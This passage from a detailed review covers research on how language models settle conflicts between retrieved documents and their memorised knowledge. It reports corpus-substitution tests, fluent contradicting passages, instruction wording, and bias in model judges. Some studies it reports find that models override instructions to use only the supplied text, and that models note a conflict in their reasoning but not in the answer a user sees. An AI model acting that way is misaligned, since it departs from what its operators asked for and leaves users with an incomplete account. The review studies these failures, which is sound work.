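| 1 | 48.5 | 10.1 | 61.1 | 28.8 | 14.1 |
| 5 | 72.9 | 2.7 | 53.1 | 44.2 | 4.8 |
| 20 | 83.1 | 1.0 | 50.0 | 49.0 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 88.7 | 2.4 | 64.5 | 33.1 | 3.6 |

On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the ratio fell from 34.8 percent with one passage to 8.5 percent with 100. The number of passages seems to matter more in training than in the test. On Natural Questions, a model trained with 100 passages had a ratio of only 1.5 percent when tested with one.

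Chen and colleagues conclude that these models answer mostly from the passages when retrieval is good. With 20 passages, the original answers did become rare, and the memorization ratio was only 2 percent. But almost half the answers matched neither the original nor the substitute (the "other" column), which is a reason for some caution about the conclusion. The researchers also warn that memorization would not stay rare with much worse retrieval, or in models that hold far more knowledge.

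Memory seemed to matter more when the passages disagreed. Chen and colleagues replaced the answer in only half of the passages that contained it, chosen at random. On Natural Questions, the model then gave the original answer 52 percent of the time and the substitute 25 percent, compared with 59 and 15 percent on TriviaQA. The researchers infer that the model used its memory to choose between the conflicting answers.

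The model could also have given the original answers more often than the substitutes because the substitutes were implausible. One swap made "Heartbreak Hotel" the team that the Lions played on Thanksgiving. With half the passages altered, the memorization ratio was 62 percent on questions whose answers had never appeared in fine-tuning and 71 percent on questions whose answers had. A ratio near 50 percent would indicate no preference. Fine-tuning therefore explains only part of the preference for original answers, and the rest could come from earlier training or from implausible substitutes.

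### Models that can only copy

One way to prevent a model's memory from overriding the passage is to make the model copy its answer from the text. A span-extraction model marks the beginning and end of a phrase in the passage, and that phrase is the answer. It cannot answer "Germany" if the word no longer appears in the passage. When Longpre and colleagues ran corpus substitution on a model of this kind, the memorization ratio fell almost to zero, as they expected.

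This is an advantage over models that write freely, and it does not depend on how the model behaves. But after the swap, at least 15 percent of the answers that had been correct changed to something other than the original or the substitute. On news questions, which were unlike the training data, the share was 27 percent.

The researchers examined 40 of these answers as well. A quarter were variants of the substitute, such as part of a longer name, and a tenth still referred to the original entity. The remaining 65 percent were unrelated phrases from the passage. In one such error, the question was how many farmers there are in the United States. The altered passage mentioned the nonsensical "1000 sq metres farmers" and 757,900 agricultural workers, and the model answered "757,900".

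The 15 percent figure probably overstates the damage. It includes near misses, and the test counts only questions that the model had originally answered correctly, so changes can only make the result worse. In *On the Robustness of Reading Comprehension Models to Entity Renaming*, Yan, Xiao and colleagues (2021) included all questions with suitable answers, so new correct answers could offset new errors. They renamed the answer throughout the passage, and in the question if it appeared there. When the replacement names came from the same test set, the accuracy of BERT, another span-extraction model, fell only from 64.4 to 62.0 percent on Natural Questions.

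On TriviaQA, however, accuracy fell from 73.4 to 59.0 percent. TriviaQA pairs questions with passages selected because they contain the answer's words, so a passage might include the right name without giving any reason to choose it. Yan and colleagues suggest that models trained on such passages learn to rely on what they know about particular names. This fits the effect of poor retrieval on T5, though TriviaQA also differs from Natural Questions in other ways. A larger version of BERT lost about as much accuracy as the smaller one.

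In extract-then-answer systems, copying the answer from the passage keeps out remembered words that aren't in the passage, but memory may still influence which words are copied. A selector that relies on familiar names to recognize relevant sentences could also pass on the wrong sentence after a name changes, and then even a perfect answerer could not recover.

A model can also copy an answer that the passage doesn't support. Chen and colleagues took passages that answered questions correctly and negated the sentences containing the answer. For a question about when the Bills, an American football team, last won their division, "the 1995 Bills won the AFC East" became "the 1995 Bills did not win the AFC East". Even after they negated every such sentence, the model gave the original answer more than 70 percent of the time. It may have remembered some of these answers, but copying is more likely,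 because about 97 percent of its answers to ordinary questions were phrases from the retrieved passages. A system could display the negated sentence as its evidence, and a user who only checked that the year appeared there would miss the error.

### Whether odd passages explain the results

A common objection to the test is that swapping names produces strange passages, which a model might reasonably disregard. Fluency ratings were 84 percent for corpus substitution and 98 percent for unaltered passages, so swapping does make some passages worse. The ratings also understate the problem, because graders judged only whether the new name was grammatical, not whether the passage was plausible, as with a declaration of war on Taiwan in 1917.

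The graders also marked the phrase in each passage that answered the question. They chose the expected answer in 91 percent of the unaltered passages and 82 percent of those with corpus substitutions. Even a careful reader would therefore not always give the substitute, but would still give it far more often than the Natural Questions model, which rarely exceeded 50 percent.

Some of the strangeness comes from incomplete replacement. Ju and colleagues, who used a similar method to build a training set in 2026, acknowledge that their method does not update pronouns or shortened names. A passage can then name a woman and call her "he", or replace "the Houston Astros" but leave "the Astros" in place.

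After a name is swapped, the rest of the passage can also still point to the original answer. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) give the example of a passage in which London is the capital of the USA and has the Washington Monument. They found that models often resisted swapped passages but usually accepted fluent ones written to support the false answer. So even if a model often overrode the passages in the 2021 test, that doesn't show it would resist a well-written document as often.

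Xie and colleagues also suspect that larger models resist more because they notice incoherence better. That may be part of the reason, but larger models still tended to favor memory when Fouilhé and colleagues gave them prompts about capitals that contained only one false sentence and no surrounding details to clash with it. Changing only the wording of the question in those experiments could shift the share of remembered answers by 80 percentage points or more, which is another reason not to treat any single rate as a property of a model.

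Odd passages are a poor explanation for the effect of familiarity, however. The same program altered both sets of questions, yet the memorization ratio was 27.1 percent for familiar questions and 1.5 percent for unfamiliar ones. Odd passages also can't easily explain the effect of training passages, because the models were trained differently but took the same test. These comparisons are therefore more reliable than the rates themselves.

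*MemoReason* (2026) reduces the incoherence by replacing entities in documents while keeping each document consistent with a set of rules, and tests how well models reason about the altered documents. For recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, accuracy fell as the share of fictitious entities rose toward 50 percent, then partly recovered as the share approached 100 percent. The proposed explanation is that a half-altered document makes new claims about entities the model still recognizes, so its memory conflicts with the text. This is plausible, but accuracy alone does not show whether the wrong answers came from memory.

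## Fluent contradicting documents, from 2023 to the models of 2026

Since 2023, researchers have tested models on naturally written passages that contradict what the models remember, real documents that correct their mistakes, and single false sentences. Models follow these texts much more readily than passages with swapped names, and some recent commercial models follow them almost every time when given no other evidence. Models still answer from memory mainly when the remembered answer also appears in the input or the text's claim is hard to believe.

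### Passages written against the model's own answer

Xie and colleagues first asked eight models questions without giving them any evidence. In their running example, a model answered that the chief scientist of Google DeepMind is Demis Hassabis and added a paragraph about how he founded and led the company. The researchers treated the answer and paragraph as the model's memory, whether or not they were true, and dropped any question the model declined to answer. They then chose a rival answer of the same type, "Jeff Dean", and had ChatGPT write a passage from scratch to support it.

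The researchers ran two checks before using a pair of passages. A separate model confirmed that each passage supported its answer, and it was right on 99 percent of the 200 examples they graded by hand. The model under test also had to repeat its original answer when it read its own paragraph. On the main question set, the models changed between 2 and 17 percent of their answers at this step, and the researchers discarded those questions because the answers were probably not firm memories. This is an improvement on the 2021 test, which had no closed-book step.

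The passages that remain are fluent even when absurd. In one, Néma, a town in Mauritania, is the capital of the Kingdom of France and home to the royal palace. The model reads the evidence and chooses its remembered answer, the rival answer or "uncertain".

The table gives memorization ratios, in percent, for PopQA, a set of about 14,000 factual questions, each listed with the number of Wikipedia page views its subject gets. The ratio leaves out "uncertain" answers, but the models rarely chose that option on these questions.

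| Model | Two opposing passages | One supporting, one opposing | Two supporting, two opposing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.7 | 43.0 | 63.3 |
| GPT-4 | 8.9 | 65.4 | 75.4 |
| PaLM 2 | 15.8 | 56.8 | 53.9 |
| Qwen-7B | 2.3 | 52.3 | 63.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2.6 | 58.4 | 65.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.0 | 58.4 | 62.9 |
| Vicuna-7B | 1.7 | 45.9 | 56.2 |
| Vicuna-33B | 4.6 | 51.7 | 75.7 |

When all the evidence contradicted their memory, six of the eight models gave the remembered answer less than 5 percent of the time. The researchers also read 50 cases in which a model had kept its answer despite the evidence. They found a reasonable explanation for 34 of them, such as an ambiguous passage or a claim that defied common sense.

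The models accepted opposing passages less consistently on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several facts to answer. With two opposing passages, the ratio was 44.9 percent for Vicuna-7B, 32.1 percent for Vicuna-33B, and between 2.6 and 18.1 percent for the other models.

### When the remembered answer has support too

The ratios jump when the models are given one passage on each side. Xie and colleagues call this a strong confirmation bias, meaning that the models prefer evidence that agrees with what they already hold. A model with no preference would score about 50 percent. GPT-4 scored 65.4 percent, but ChatGPT and Vicuna-7B chose the remembered answer less than half the time, so "strong" fits GPT-4 better than the other two. With two passages on each side, all eight models favored memory, though some of the added passages came from Wikipedia, so the number of passages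 was not the only change. GPT-4's preference was strongest for the most popular subjects, where its ratio reached 80 percent.

The models may have preferred the supporting passage because its wording was familiar, as it was originally the model's own writing. A further experiment with ChatGPT makes this unlikely to be the full explanation. The researchers cut one of the two passages down to its bare answer and left the other intact. When they cut the opposing passage, ChatGPT's choice of the rival answer fell from 56.7 to 18.8 percent. When they cut the supporting passage, its choice of the remembered answer barely changed, from 42.7 to 43.9 percent. ChatGPT's choice therefore depended much less on the rest of the passage when the answer matched its memory.

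The order of the passages also mattered, in some models more than anything else. Llama 2 7B had a ratio of 33.3 percent when the supporting passage came first and 82.8 percent when the opposing one did, so it favored whichever it read last. PaLM 2 did the same, while GPT-4 hardly reacted to order. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, instead found a consistent bias toward earlier evidence in seven models. The ratios in the table come from passages in random order, so position bias shouldn't distort them, but in a single run with a fixed order it could easily look like a preference for memory.

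### How far the document departs from the truth

A passage about Néma is plainly false, but other false passages are much easier to believe. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) varied how believable the false answers were. It collected more than 1,200 questions on drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, each with a document that answers it, and changed the answer in the document by set amounts. It multiplied doses, records and news figures by factors from 0.1 to 10 and moved years by up to a century. It changed names to three different degrees, so that Bob Green could become Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

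When the closed-book answer was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o followed the document 60.8 percent of the time and kept its own answer 32.7 percent of the time. Claude Opus followed the document 31.3 percent of the time and kept its own answer 58.5 percent of the time. So a model may keep its remembered answer even when the only document it is given contradicts that answer.

Much of this resistance probably comes from the extreme changes. The further a value was from the model's own answer, the less often the model adopted it. The researchers also measured the model's confidence, as the average probability it gave to the tokens of its closed-book answer. For every ten-point rise in that probability, the rate of following the document fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject.

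When the document was right and the model's own answer wrong, the six models kept the wrong answer only 4 to 7 percent of the time. This may be partly because models tend to be less sure of their wrong answers. The correct documents also contained no absurd values.

Wu and colleagues count it as an error when a model repeats a false document, and by that measure Claude Opus does best, with an accuracy of 74.3 percent. An operator who wants answers to rest on the selected documents would rank the models differently, because a model that silently corrects its documents is doing what an evidence bottleneck is meant to prevent. The researchers also propose deliberately overriding the documents by returning the closed-book answer whenever the model is relatively more confident in it. This method raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5 to 75.4 percent.

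GPT-4o also kept its correct answer from memory more often when it was given four more related documents alongside the altered one (53.5 percent of cases, up from 35.5 percent). Some of the extra documents may have contained the true value, in which case they had the same effect as a supporting passage.

### Real documents that correct a mistake

Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024), in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, looked for questions that a model got wrong without evidence, then gave it a genuine passage with the right answer. For example, a model answers that the inventor Nikola Tesla caught malaria in 1873, and the passage states that he caught cholera. The usual test contradicts a true memory with a false passage. Theirs is closer to the situation of an operator who updates the documents and hopes the model will follow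 them.

Across six question sets and three open models, the models kept their wrong remembered answer in only 0.1 to 6.2 percent of cases. Llama 2 7B and Mixtral, a larger open model, each switched to the correct answer about 77 percent of the time. They gave a new wrong answer about 21 percent of the time, so they misread the passage roughly ten times as often as they let memory override it.

Kortukov and colleagues conclude that models' tendency to ignore contradictory documents is not a significant practical problem. Their figures support this for the models and passages they tested, but the test conditions made the models more likely to follow the documents. Wrong memories are probably weaker than right ones, and the researchers selected prompts for accuracy, including one that told the model to extract its answer directly from the context. They also always supplied a passage containing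 the answer, which a real retriever often fails to do.

Failures did occur, and they were more likely when the passage mentioned the model's remembered answer. For example, one question asks who the main performer was at a Super Bowl halftime show. The passage names Coldplay as the headliner, with Beyoncé and Bruno Mars as guests, but the model still gives its remembered answer, Beyoncé. In Llama 2 7B, the remembered answer appeared in the passage in 32 to 88 percent of such failures, depending on the question set, but in only 5 to 28 percent of all cases. The researchers call this pattern parametric bias.

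To test this, the researchers added the remembered answer to the prompt after the passage, under the label "Unrelated text". On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, Llama 2 7B then kept its wrong answer 12.0 percent of the time instead of 0.4 percent, and its accuracy fell from 90.3 to 77.3 percent. The model might also have sometimes answered with an unrelated name put in the same place, so memory may not account for the whole effect. When the researchers instead blanked out the remembered answer in passages that contained it, the models kept fewer wrong answers, but accuracy did not generally improve, apparently because some of the models couldn't find the right answer.

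### One false sentence and five recent models

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) gives the most detailed results for recent models. It argues that earlier studies disagreed partly because they put models in different situations. A model may see only a contradicting document, may already have stated its own answer, or may have been told which source to trust.

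The tests use 450 PopQA questions in three equal groups, from obscure subjects with as few as 27 page views a month to famous ones with hundreds of thousands. For each question, a program picked a false answer of the same type and stated it in one plain sentence. For example, one sentence names David Nutter as the director of a little-known film that Gus Trikonis directed.

Each model first answered the bare question. It then faced the false sentence in three ways:

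- The sentence came directly before the question, with no instructions.
- The prompt first reported the model's earlier answer, with the words "You said", and then gave the sentence and the question.
- The conversation already contained the question and the model's own answer. A new message announced that a new source disagreed, gave the sentence and repeated the question.

A program searched each reply for the false answer and the remembered one, then classified the reply as following the false sentence, keeping the remembered answer, or neither. The table gives percentages, and its last three columns show how often the model followed the false sentence.

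| Model | Closed-book accuracy | Sentence alone | Prompt reports earlier answer | Earlier answer in conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.0 | 99.1 | 94.2 | 85.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.0 | 98.4 | 98.2 | 84.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.2 | 97.6 | 97.1 | 96.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 39.6 | 96.0 | 80.2 | 53.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.1 | 84.7 | 70.0 | 72.5 |

When given only the sentence, four of the five models followed it at least 96 percent of the time. When the conversation also contained their own answer, Claude and GPT-5.5 followed the sentence about 14 percentage points less often, and DeepSeek about 43 points less often. About a quarter of DeepSeek's replies matched neither its own answer nor the one in the sentence, so it wasn't always defending its answer when it didn't follow the sentence.

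The models' closed-book accuracy was only 40 to 62 percent, so they might have followed the false sentence because they didn't know the correct answer. The paper partly tests this explanation. When the prompt reported the model's earlier answer, GPT-5.5 still followed the false sentence on 98.2 percent of the questions it had answered correctly, and Claude did so on 93.2 percent. Llama followed it on only 56.6 percent of the questions it had answered correctly, compared with 83.0 percent of the others.

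### Famous facts resist more

In the conversation version, the subject's popularity made a large difference for Claude, GPT-5.5 and Llama, but hardly any for Gemini. Claude followed the false sentence for 95.3 percent of the obscure subjects and 71.7 percent of the famous ones. The rate fell from 94.6 to 71.0 percent for GPT-5.5 and from 84.6 to 53.8 percent for Llama. (The paper's discussion of safety gives 94.6 percent as GPT-5.5's rate for famous facts, but its results table lists that as the rate for obscure ones.) With the sentence alone, popularity had a large effect only on Llama. Claude's rate was 98.7 percent even for famous subjects.

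In the conversation version, memory probably adds to whatever influence the model's earlier answer has. That answer is now part of the input, and the model might repeat it just to stay consistent. But consistency alone would not explain why models resist contradiction more on famous subjects, because the earlier answer is in the conversation for obscure subjects too.

Popularity may not be the best measure of how firmly a model holds a fact. Augenstein reports that a fact's tendency to change over time predicted resistance to context better than popularity did, with changeable facts being harder to update. Jeripity Venkata looked for a related effect by counting edits to each subject's Wikidata entry, and found none. The two results are compatible, because PopQA mostly asks about facts that do not change, such as who directed a film or wrote a book. Augenstein's finding is the more worrying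 of the two for a pipeline whose documents report new office-holders or prices.

### "Only this document" and "your own knowledge"

Changing the instructions had the largest effect in the paper. For 100 of the questions, Jeripity Venkata gave each model the same false sentence under two prompts. The prompts followed a distinction that Sun, Bai and Dredze had drawn between tasks that require the document and tasks that require memory. One prompt told the model to answer only from the document and to use no prior knowledge. The other told it to use its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors.

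Under the document-only prompt, all five models followed the false sentence in 100 percent of the replies that gave either answer. Under the own-knowledge prompt, the figure fell to 6.1 percent for GPT-5.5, 7.6 for Claude, 11.8 for Gemini, 50.6 for Llama and 70.8 for DeepSeek. The commercial models could evidently still use their memory when shown the false sentence. DeepSeek mostly repeated the document even when warned not to rely on it.

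These percentages leave out replies that matched neither answer, which the paper does not make clear. Its breakdown by popularity, which seems to count every reply, implies that Claude followed the document on 5 of the 100 questions. Five is 7.6 percent of about 66, so the other 34 or so replies would have matched neither answer. By the same arithmetic, nearly half of Gemini's replies matched neither. The paper's figure of 92.4 percent for Claude's trained answers therefore applies only to the replies that the program could classify. The contrast between the prompts is much too large to be overturned by this omission, but the own-knowledge prompt restored the remembered answer less reliably than the headline numbers suggest.

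### How much weight the 2026 results can bear

The study has one author, and its scoring is crude. The program searched replies for names but ignored words of fewer than six letters, so it could miss short surnames. It could also misjudge a reply that mentioned the false answer only to reject it. Some of the false answers were bizarre, such as an Assyrian king as the father of the American politician Rand Paul. Such answers would tend to make models follow the documents less often, so they don't explain the high rates of following.

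A bigger limitation is that the evidence was always a single sentence that answered the question in almost the same words, leaving nothing to misread. Real passages surround the answer with other names, and on such passages the older models that Kortukov and colleagues tested gave wrong answers that did not come from memory about a fifth of the time. A rate of 99 percent on one-sentence evidence is therefore best read as an upper limit for a pipeline that gives the model longer text.

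Jeripity Venkata's follow-up, *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), gives similar figures. Under a document-only prompt, eight model versions followed the false answer 95.0 to 99.0 percent of the time on 200 PopQA questions. The repetition is useful but not independent, since both studies have the same author.

The follow-up also asked models to explain their reasoning, but the explanations didn't readily show whether the document or memory had decided an answer. The facts they stated gave a reader little idea of which way the answer would go. The follow-up measured the similarity between pairs of explanations that a model wrote for the same question under different prompts. Pairs with opposite conclusions scored 0.78, nearly as high as the 0.82 for pairs with the same conclusion, while unrelated explanations averaged 0.14. In one case, Claude described Tsutomu Seki in two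 replies as an astronomer who had discovered comets, but partly accepted a claim that he was a politician in one reply and rejected it in the other.

Independent results from 2026 are less uniform. Fouilhé and colleagues tested 31 open models and found that replacing a single false sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens made the false answer more probable in all of them, typically by 19 percentage points, which agrees with the 2023 result. But after one false sentence, the models still gave the remembered capital of a country about 30 percent of the time, far more often than the recent commercial models kept their answers. Most of the 31 models are older or smaller than the commercial ones, and their prompts did not tell them to trust the text.

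Newer training does not reliably fix this either. The stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant lowered the use of memory by 12.7 points on average in the Qwen3 models but raised it by 20.9 points in the Instruct versions of Ministral-3.

In *CRiT-QA*, Yun, Kwon and Kim (2026) used harder questions, which require the model to combine two to four facts from different passages. They replaced every fact in the chain with a fictional one, rewrote the passages to match, and told the models to use only the context. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave exactly the expected answer to 59.1 percent of the questions with the original passages and 50.9 percent with the rewritten ones. The much smaller Qwen2.5-7B scored 35.0 and 24.8 percent.

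The models may have lost points without overriding the passages from memory, either because the rewritten passages are harder to read or because memory had helped with the original ones. In the paper's example of such help, a model given no passages correctly named the founder of the company that distributed the film *UHF*. If a model can do that, its score with true passages partly reflects memory, and replacing the facts removes that help.

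### When the evidence agrees with memory

A conflict test shows whether a model follows its memory or the document when the two disagree, but not how much the source it rejects contributes when they agree, as they usually do in practice.

Suppose a toy answerer gives 5 points to a name that the passage clearly states and 3 points to the name it remembers, then answers with the highest-scoring name. Asked for Australia's capital with a passage naming Sydney, it gives Sydney 5 points and Canberra 3, so it answers "Sydney". In a conflict test with clear passages, this answerer would follow the evidence 100 percent of the time. If the passage names Canberra instead, Canberra gets 8 points, 3 of them from memory. With the passage that places the capital between Sydney and Melbourne, no name gets 5 points, and it answers "Canberra" because of the 3 points from memory.

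Real models do not keep score like this, but some of their behavior is consistent with it. ChatGPT accepted a bare assertion when it matched memory and usually rejected one that didn't, which suggests that a model needs less evidence for a claim that agrees with its memory. In the Super Bowl example, the model answered with a remembered name that had only incidental support in the passage. Kortukov and colleagues likewise conclude that a model's performance with documents depends partly on what it remembers, even though the models they tested rarely kept a wrong answer.

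High rates of following the passage are evidence that the models aren't ignoring it, because they show that the answer changes with the passage. The recent commercial models therefore come close to meeting the sensitivity requirement for short, clear statements. They could still fail the stricter requirement that no remembered fact contributes to the answer, and testing them with more contradicting sentences would not reveal this. A test for the stricter requirement has to weaken the evidence or remove the answer from it, then check whether the model still gives the answer.

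## The same conflict under different instructions

Operators who want answers based on the supplied documents usually say so in the prompt. With one-sentence documents, Jeripity Venkata found that telling the model to use its own knowledge mostly reversed the results of telling it to use only the document. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2026) tested full passages and several kinds of task, and found that a source usually still affects the answer even when the prompt tells the model to ignore it.

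### One fact, several tasks

Sun and colleagues took questions with at least two documented answers from two existing collections. One question is about the most common occupation in the village of Kodimunai. According to one text, a significant number of residents have fishing-related jobs, while according to another, many work in fields such as IT, medicine and engineering.

To find out which answer a model held in memory, the researchers showed it each answer separately and asked, in several wordings, whether it was correct. They kept a question only if the model consistently accepted one answer and rejected the other. If a model accepts fishing as the correct answer, the passage about IT and medicine contradicts its memory, and the researchers can use that same passage in four tasks.

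| Task | What the prompt asks for | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| No knowledge | copy the sentence that answers the question | the sentence about IT and medicine |
| Passage only | answer strictly from the passage, without outside knowledge | IT, medicine, engineering, trading |
| Memory only | ignore the passage and answer from your own belief | fishing |
| Both | combine your own knowledge with the passage and list every correct choice | both of these |

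In every task except copying, the model chose from four options, which here also included farming and aerospace engineering. A fifth task imitated ordinary retrieval by giving the model both passages and asking for an answer that reflected both.

The conflicts have two levels of plausibility. A high-plausibility conflict uses the other documented answer and the passage that supports it, as in the Kodimunai example. For a low-plausibility conflict, GPT-4o rewrote a passage so that it contradicted both the model's memory and common knowledge or logic. In one example, the United States Navy starts using the Whitehead torpedo in 1752, although the documented dates are 1892 and 1894. Two models checked that each passage led to its intended answer, and people reviewed a small sample.

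The memory check left a different set of questions for each model, from 177 questions for OLMo2-7B to 7,250 for GPT-5.2. Comparisons between models are therefore only approximate, but each model's scores across tasks and passages come from a single set of questions.

### What the conflict does to each task

Each cell below gives three scores, for passages that agree with the model's memory, conflict with it plausibly, and conflict with it implausibly. The passage-only and memory-only scores are percentages of correct answers. The other two columns give F1, a score out of 100 that allows partial credit.

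| Model | No knowledge | Passage only | Memory only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 54.4 / 66.2 / 74.3 | 56.8 / 48.9 / 55.1 | 55.7 / 11.9 / 31.2 | 48.2 / 39.0 / 50.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 76.7 / 77.3 / 85.2 | 65.3 / 28.5 / 38.2 | 62.6 / 18.4 / 51.4 | 62.5 / 31.5 / 54.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.1 / 71.4 / 80.4 | 78.8 / 47.2 / 42.6 | 82.8 / 48.5 / 62.5 | 84.4 / 61.5 / 69.0 |
| OLMo2-13B | 67.4 / 67.3 / 73.4 | 25.9 / 16.0 / 4.8 | 57.5 / 31.6 / 50.4 | 76.1 / 57.2 / 42.7 |
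| Qwen2.5-14B | 78.4 / 79.5 / 81.2 | 87.4 / 70.2 / 41.6 | 76.7 / 25.7 / 48.4 | 89.9 / 62.7 / 61.1 |

Conflict barely reduced how well the models copied. The largest loss was 3.7 points, and every model copied best from the implausible passages. Sun and colleagues suggest this is because odd claims are easier to pick out.

On the passage-only task, every model did worse when the passage contradicted its memory, even though the instructions were to use only the passage. Qwen2.5-14B scored 87.4 percent when the passage agreed with its memory and 41.6 percent when the passage was implausible. GPT-5.2, which is missing from the paper's full table of scores, lost about 31 points in the same comparison. Both Qwen models lost more than that in the table, although the paper describes GPT-5.2's loss as the largest of any model.

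Sun and colleagues conclude that the models kept relying on memory when they were not supposed to. The copying results support this, because they suggest the models could usually find the relevant sentence. But the size of the drop doesn't measure how often memory overrode the passage, because memory may also have raised the scores with agreeing passages. The paper also doesn't report how many of the wrong passage-only answers matched what the models remembered. Some could be misreadings, particularly for OLMo2-13B, which scored 25.9 percent with agreeing passages, about what guessing among four options would give.

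A follow-up experiment varied the force of the instruction from "Try to answer based on" to "You MUST strictly and exclusively use". The researchers report that the overall pattern stayed the same, but their passage-only figures for Mistral-7B show the opposite of the main result. With the neutral wording, it scored 44.8 percent with agreeing passages and 57.5 percent with plausible conflicts, compared with 65.3 and 28.5 percent in the main experiment. The paper does not explain the difference, so Mistral's passage-only result is weak evidence in either direction. Forceful wording didn't reliably improve scores. Averaged over all tasks, it raised Mistral's score from 46.5 to 49.5 and lowered OLMo2-7B's from 44.5 to 30.8.

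The results were more consistent when the prompt told the model to answer from memory and ignore everything it had been given. A plausible conflicting passage still cut accuracy by 26 to 56 percentage points. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 89.2 to 33.7 percent, but was 71.8 percent when the passage was implausible. With plausible conflicts, Mistral's accuracy was 18.5 percent under the weakest wording of the instruction and only 23.1 percent under the strongest.

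Interference runs both ways, and which direction is stronger depends partly on how believable the passage is. In all five open models, plausible passages disturbed answers meant to come only from memory more than memory disturbed answers meant to come only from the passage. With implausible passages, memory interfered more in four of the five.

### Giving both answers

The task that asks for both sources comes closest of the four to giving a careful reader what they would want, an answer that shows where the passage and the model's memory disagree. The drop in its scores is hard to interpret because a conflict seems to raise the number of expected answers from one to two. Naming only one of the two gives an F1 of 67, so a model can score around 60 without ever reporting the disagreement. When scored on exact matches with the expected pair, a stricter measure, no open model exceeded 2.1 percent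 on plausible conflicts, and three scored zero.

Newer models also tend not to mention conflicts. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, gave five recent models multiple-choice questions with documents supporting a wrong answer. They used only questions that the models reliably answered correctly without a document, and asked for a short justification with each answer. About a third of the responses flagged the conflict. On most of the question sets, the models usually adopted the document's answer.

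Gemini and two open models noted the conflict considerably more often in their reasoning than in the justification that a user would see. A user could therefore get an answer with no warning even when the model's reasoning had mentioned the conflict. Every model that Luo and colleagues tested was also more likely to flag the conflict when it kept the remembered answer. This is a problem for an operator who wants both the document's answer and a warning, because the models tended to give one or the other.

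### Explaining or repeating the passage

Sun and colleagues also tested whether "rationales" make a model follow the conflicting passage. These are explanations that GPT-4o, not the model under test, wrote and added to the passage. The rationale for Kodimunai is that rising education and better links to nearby cities have moved residents out of fishing and into the professions.

The added explanations raised passage-only accuracy in four of the five open models. Qwen2.5-14B improved from 70.2 to 85.5 percent, close to the 87.4 percent it scored with agreeing passages. On the memory-only task, the same explanations lowered accuracy in all five models, and Qwen2.5-14B fell from 25.7 to 4.1 percent. The explanations made the passage more persuasive whether or not the model was supposed to use it.

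Explaining a passage also makes it longer, so the researchers added a control that repeated the original passage to about the same length. Repetition worked about as well as explanation on the passage-only task and hurt performance less on the memory-only task.

This remedy is easy to apply, but the retrieval task shows a drawback. That task supplies one passage for each answer, and the right response reports both. The researchers sorted the wrong responses by which answer they contained. Repeating the conflicting passage raised the share that gave only its answer from 23.1 to 48.1 percent and lowered the share that gave only the remembered answer from 37.4 to 14.6 percent. Sun and colleagues attribute this partly to a tendency to favor whatever appears most often. A retriever that returns three copies of the same press release could unintentionally have the same effect.

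### Bias in model judges

Many developers use a second language model, called a judge, to check whether an answer matches a reference answer or source passage. The judge is supposed to use only the text it is given, but like a model answering questions, it may rely on its memory instead.

Sun and colleagues noticed this because one of their source collections used a model as a judge. They had GPT-4o and two people grade 50 free-text answers. The two people's agreement was 0.90 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. GPT-4o's agreement with the people averaged 0.79.

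In one disagreement, the question was whether a toothache can be treated at home, and the reference answer was "Yes". The altered passage recommended sandpaper and motor oil, and the answer under review repeated that advice. GPT-4o marked the answer incorrect because the advice was dangerous, although its instructions began "Do not fact-check or rely on world knowledge" and allowed made-up details if the main answer was right.

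This is weak evidence on its own. A gap of 0.11 on 50 answers could be partly due to chance, and in the toothache case the judge may have been reacting to danger more than to a conflict with a remembered fact. Sun and colleagues also suggest that stronger models might be worse judges, but they did not test GPT-5.2 as one.

*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) reports a more direct test. Judges graded less accurately when the researchers replaced the correct reference answer with a different one. But in cases where a judge's own belief conflicted with the original reference, swapping in a reference that matched the belief almost eliminated the loss of accuracy. The judges could evidently follow the grading procedure, and failed mainly when the reference contradicted what they remembered.

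A model that judges whether answers are grounded in a source can make two opposite errors if it relies on its own memory. Suppose the source gives Sydney as the capital of Australia. The judge may reject "Sydney", which is grounded, and accept "Canberra", which is not. A system that answers from memory could then score higher on groundedness than one that follows its sources.

The other error arises when the selection places the capital between Sydney and Melbourne without naming it. A judge that remembers the name may supply it from memory, as the answerer did, and approve "Canberra" as supported. The studies of swapped references do not test this case, but *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites work by Qian and colleagues in which judges checking citations accepted claims that the cited passage did not support.

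Using a different model as the judge may not help much, because models trained on similar web text will remember many of the same facts. The judge would then be least reliable on the questions where the answerer is most likely to use its memory. Sun and colleagues avoided the problem in their main experiments by switching to multiple-choice questions, which a program can score. A developer who needs free-text answers could at least test the judge first by giving it altered passages, each with the passage's answer and the true one, and counting how often it approves the wrong one.

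### Three kinds of user need

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Adapt to Varying User Needs?*, treated the choice between memory and retrieved passages as the user's decision. A context-exclusive prompt told the model to use only the passages, even if they were wrong, and to output "I don't know" if none was relevant. A context-first prompt allowed memory when no passage was relevant. A memory-first prompt told the model to use its own knowledge unless it was unsure.

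The researchers combined each prompt with passages that matched the model's memory, contradicted it or had nothing to do with the question. With the Australian example, the nine correct responses would be:

| Passages | Context-exclusive | Context-first | Memory-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra is the capital | Canberra | Canberra | Canberra |
| Sydney is the capital | Sydney | Sydney | Canberra |
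| off-topic | "I don't know" | Canberra | Canberra |

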